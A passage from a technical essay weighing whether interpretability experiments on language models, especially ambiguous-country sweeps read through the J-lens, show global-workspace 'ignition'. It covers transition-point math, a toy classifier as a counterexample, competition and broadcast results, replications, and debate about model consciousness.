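The ambitious explanation is that the country has entered a workspace, where every process that needs it reads the same content. A workspace has limited capacity, which isn't necessarily true of a lookup. An experimenter could test this by gradually weakening the word "Portugal", once on its own and once while the model works on an arithmetic problem. If the country uses the same limited capacity as the arithmetic, the transitions for language and continent should both require a stronger input during the arithmetic.

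Answers may still switch at different points, because different tasks can use the same content in different layers. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 63 sentences that each implied a concept, such as France, without naming it. They asked it to name either the concept or something else of the same kind. Deleting the concept's J-lens vector from layers 38 to 54 barely affected Claude's ability to name the concept, but when asked for something else, Claude named the concept anyway about five times as often.

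### One property always switches first

Suppose language always switches before continent in sweeps from Europe to South America. This order shows only that "Europe" is harder to displace than "Portuguese". It doesn't show that the model processes language first, because reversing the sweep would make continent switch first. Finding out which property the model computes first requires comparing layers.

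A single graded signal can produce a fixed order if the two properties respond to it at different levels. Let the signal follow a logistic curve of steepness β, with language switching when it reaches 40 per cent and continent when it reaches 60 per cent. The gap between the transition points is

[ln(0.6/0.4) − ln(0.4/0.6)] / β ≈ 0.81/β

If both properties depend on one shared signal, the gap between their transition points is about 18 per cent of the signal's transition width. A width of 0.10 gives a gap of about 0.02, and a width of 0.55 gives a gap of about 0.10. Pairs of countries with a sharper signal should therefore show smaller gaps, a pattern that two separate mechanisms would not necessarily produce. A chain in which language drives continent would also produce it, but the language clamp can identify a chain.

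A proponent of a workspace could argue that the signal is the country's entry into the workspace, and that two processes respond to it at different thresholds. This would require evidence that many other processes also respond to the signal. Without that evidence, the two thresholds show only an ordinary feature that two processes use.

### The properties switch independently

If the transition point for language doesn't help predict the one for continent, the experimenter should first suspect noise, because unreliable probes would give the same result. If the probes are reliable, the most likely explanation is that two mechanisms work directly from the mixture. The experimenter can test this by clamping the country's name.

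This pattern bears on a distinction that Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long (2026) draw in *Consciousness and cognitive access in LLMs*, one of the invited commentaries on the J-space work. They separate three claims of increasing strength:

- *Privileged set*: some representations are available for reasoning and report.
- *Privileged stream*: these representations form a unified whole, for example because shared mechanisms control what enters and what effects it has.
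- *Workspace*: the stream also has the structure that global workspace theory describes.

They find strong evidence for a privileged set but aren't yet convinced that there is a stream. In a mere set, each representation could become available through its own mechanism. Independent switches would fit a mere set, while thresholds that vary together would be some evidence that the representations become available through a shared mechanism.

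A workspace could also hold language and continent as two separate items. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude read lists of unrelated words and counted how many of the words ranked in the J-lens top 25 at each comma. About six did across all workspace layers, but only one or two did in a single layer. If language and continent are separate items in such a small space, adding more items should push one of them out. If two mechanisms outside the workspace handle them instead, the added items should affect them less.

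### Some properties switch and others change gradually

A curve may be gradual because the property it tracks is continuous. Average temperature, for example, can take any value between those of two countries, so a readout of it could pass through intermediate values even if the model represents the country as a single content. Dehaene and Naccache allow for this in their account of the workspace, where a content can vary in intensity but its presence should be all-or-none. The fairest comparison is therefore between two categorical properties, such as language and continent.

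A probe can also produce a gradual curve by combining several features that switch at different mixtures. Training a probe for each feature would show each switch separately.

The ambitious explanation is that the properties that switch are in the workspace and those that change gradually are outside it. An experimenter could test this by changing only the question before the mixture. Gurnee and colleagues found that the name of a passage's verb tense, dialect, tone or level of formality rarely appeared in the J-lens unless they asked Claude for it.

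The country sweep could likewise follow either a question about the continent or an unrelated one. If the continent changes gradually after the unrelated question but sharply after the continent question, entering the J-space probably sharpens the switch. It would also help to read the continent with an ordinary probe. If only the J-lens score changes sharply, the model's label for the continent has become all-or-none while the underlying information still changes gradually.

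### Does the country effect count as ignition?

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents the country sweep as a test for "ignition-like effects". The paper reports some competition for access to the J-space, but says it is unclear whether this mirrors the sharp, competitive ignition in the human brain.

Dehaene and Naccache's verdict is mixed partly because of timing. They wrote that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated" in a first draft, before the Anthropic team had added the sweep. They proposed using a stimulus of graded strength, presenting stimuli exactly at the threshold to see whether the responses split into two groups, and asking the model to hold two concepts at once to see whether they interfere. They later added a note that the J-space quickly moves to an all-or-none representation of one possibility, but left the original sentence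 in place.

Their caution still seems right, because the sweep tests something slightly different from what they asked. It varies which of two countries the input favours, and some country is always present, so it shows how the model selects between two contents. The experiments on people mostly compare a content that enters with one that doesn't. The design that gradually weakens "Portugal" until no country is left would match those experiments more closely.

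The evidence for competition is also mixed. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude copy a fixed sentence while concentrating on two other items. At each copied word where one of these items appeared in the J-lens top ten, they checked whether the other did too. As a control, they measured the second item in a separate prompt, where it had no competitor.

| What Claude held in mind | Chance of finding the other item at the same word | Control |
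|---|---|---|
| Two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| A concept and an arithmetic problem | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, hardly interfered with each other, while a concept and a calculation mostly appeared at different words. When Claude had only the calculation to do, its answer reached the J-lens top five somewhere in the response in 95 per cent of trials. This fell to 72 per cent when Claude also had to hold a concept. Dehaene and Naccache describe the effect as moderate and say it is still unclear whether the limits resemble those of the human workspace. If language and continent behave like citrus fruits and farm animals, competition alone would not force them to switch together.

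Nanda is persuaded that models have a "cognitive space" for intermediate results, but he isn't convinced by every detail of the part of the paper that contains the ignition test. He offers no strong opinion on the analogy with a global workspace. He, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated several of the experiments on Qwen3.6-27B. Swapping concepts had a weak effect on what the model reported, and instructing it to hold a concept in mind worked moderately well. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to experimenter error or a weaker model.

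The list of replicated experiments does not include the ambiguous-input sweep, so the replication supports the J-lens more than it supports ignition. The evidence for a sharp switch in the same Qwen model is the transition width of 0.10 measured by Wang and Reid, which has no published control.

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) extends the J-lens to models that process images as well as text. Testing for a threshold for entry is not among the paper's stated aims, but the lens could help with this. It reads objects and colours separately from the same image, so an experimenter could lower the contrast of a photograph of a red bicycle and see whether "bicycle" and "red" stop being readable at the same contrast level. Huang and Wang also found that concepts became readable early in training, while the ability to select the ones a question needs developed later, so a readable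 concept is not necessarily one the model has selected.

Even clear evidence of ignition wouldn't settle whether a model is conscious. Butlin and colleagues consider the J-space results the most significant evidence of consciousness from research on language models' internal mechanisms, but they remain highly uncertain about subjective experience. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) combine confidence in different theories with evidence about a system. Their illustrative probabilities for current language models range from below 0.01 to about 0.8. This spread comes from the assumptions, and Chandaria and colleagues warn against treating it as an empirical range.

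### A shared switch doesn't require a workspace

A very small classifier could also make language and continent switch together. Suppose it passes everything about the input x(α) through one middle unit,

u(α) = σ( k (w·x(α) − c) )

and computes a score for each property p from that unit alone:

y_p(α) = a_p + b_p u(α)

Rescaling each score to run from 0 to 1 removes a_p and b_p and leaves the same curve for every property, so all the properties switch together in every trial. If w·x(α) rises from 0 to 1 over the sweep and k is 40, the transition width is about 0.11, close to the width in Qwen3.6-27B. If c changes with the carrier sentence, the properties' transition points are perfectly correlated across sentences. With enough variation in c, responses to one ambiguous mixture also split into two groups.

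This classifier therefore reproduces the main results that an experimenter might take for ignition, although it only sorts inputs into two classes. It can't retain information about a country while doing something else, or use that information for a task it wasn't built to do.

Butlin and colleagues list four conditions for a global workspace: specialised modules working in parallel, a bottleneck with limited capacity, broadcast to all the modules, and selection that depends on what the workspace already contains. The classifier has a crude bottleneck, and all its outputs take their input from the same unit, but it has no modules and no selection of this kind. So a sweep in which everything switches together can't reveal whether a language model has those modules or that selection.

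Other experiments provide some evidence for broadcast. Gurnee and colleagues found that MLPs in the workspace layers amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. They also identified the 1 per cent of attention heads that best copy J-lens content between positions. They then added a concept to the model's hidden states and asked the model what they had added. Switching off those heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random heads didn't reduce it.

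Butlin and colleagues object that the J-lens selects directions for their effect on later output, so they should be unusually influential. They also find the evidence from attention heads inconclusive, because average scores could hide heads that copy only fragments of the J-space. The experiment on reported concepts partly addresses this second objection, since it measures a loss of function, but it doesn't show that the same heads are used in every process.

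Selection is the least understood condition. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not identified the mechanism that brings a representation into the J-space. Showing that a carrier sentence moves the transition point isn't enough to show selection by the current contents, because changing c in the small classifier has the same effect.

### Would separate switches refute a workspace?

Separate switches wouldn't by themselves refute a workspace, because under the theory, most processing happens outside the workspace. Claude can track how many characters a line contains and break the line at the right place without the count appearing in the J-lens. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position over a range of layers, Claude did about as well as before at judging sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions, but much worse at reasoning that needs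 an unstated intermediate step. If language is in the workspace and continent is outside it, they can switch at different mixtures without contradicting the theory.

This makes the theory hard to test unless the experimenter decides beforehand which properties belong in the workspace. One way to do so is to ask about both properties at the start of the prompt and include only trials in which both appear in the J-lens at α = 0 and at α = 1.

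If the two properties still switch at different points, that would count against the view that a country's properties enter the workspace together. Dehaene and Naccache lean towards a similar view when they suggest that the J-space may hold a single "state of mind" instead of dozens of independent contents. The result would be consistent with a workspace that admits properties one at a time.

Even this test can be ambiguous because the J-lens lists words without showing how they belong together, a limitation Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. A readout containing both "Spanish" and "Europe" could describe Spain, or it could combine Argentina's language with Portugal's continent. Checking for other facts about Spain, such as its capital, can help distinguish these cases.

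### Inferring one property from another

Inferring one property from a readout of another is reasonably safe only if the two agree on new examples, switch together in single trials, and keep doing so when the experimenter changes one of them directly. The evidence should come from the same model, layer and kind of text, and the state should be well away from a transition. Even then, the facts have to support the inference. A state that reads as Portuguese could represent Brazil, so it doesn't establish that the continent is Europe, and identifying the country first is safer. A missing word in the J-lens is only weak evidence that the property is missing. If the second property matters, a separate probe for it usually takes so little work that there is no need to infer it.
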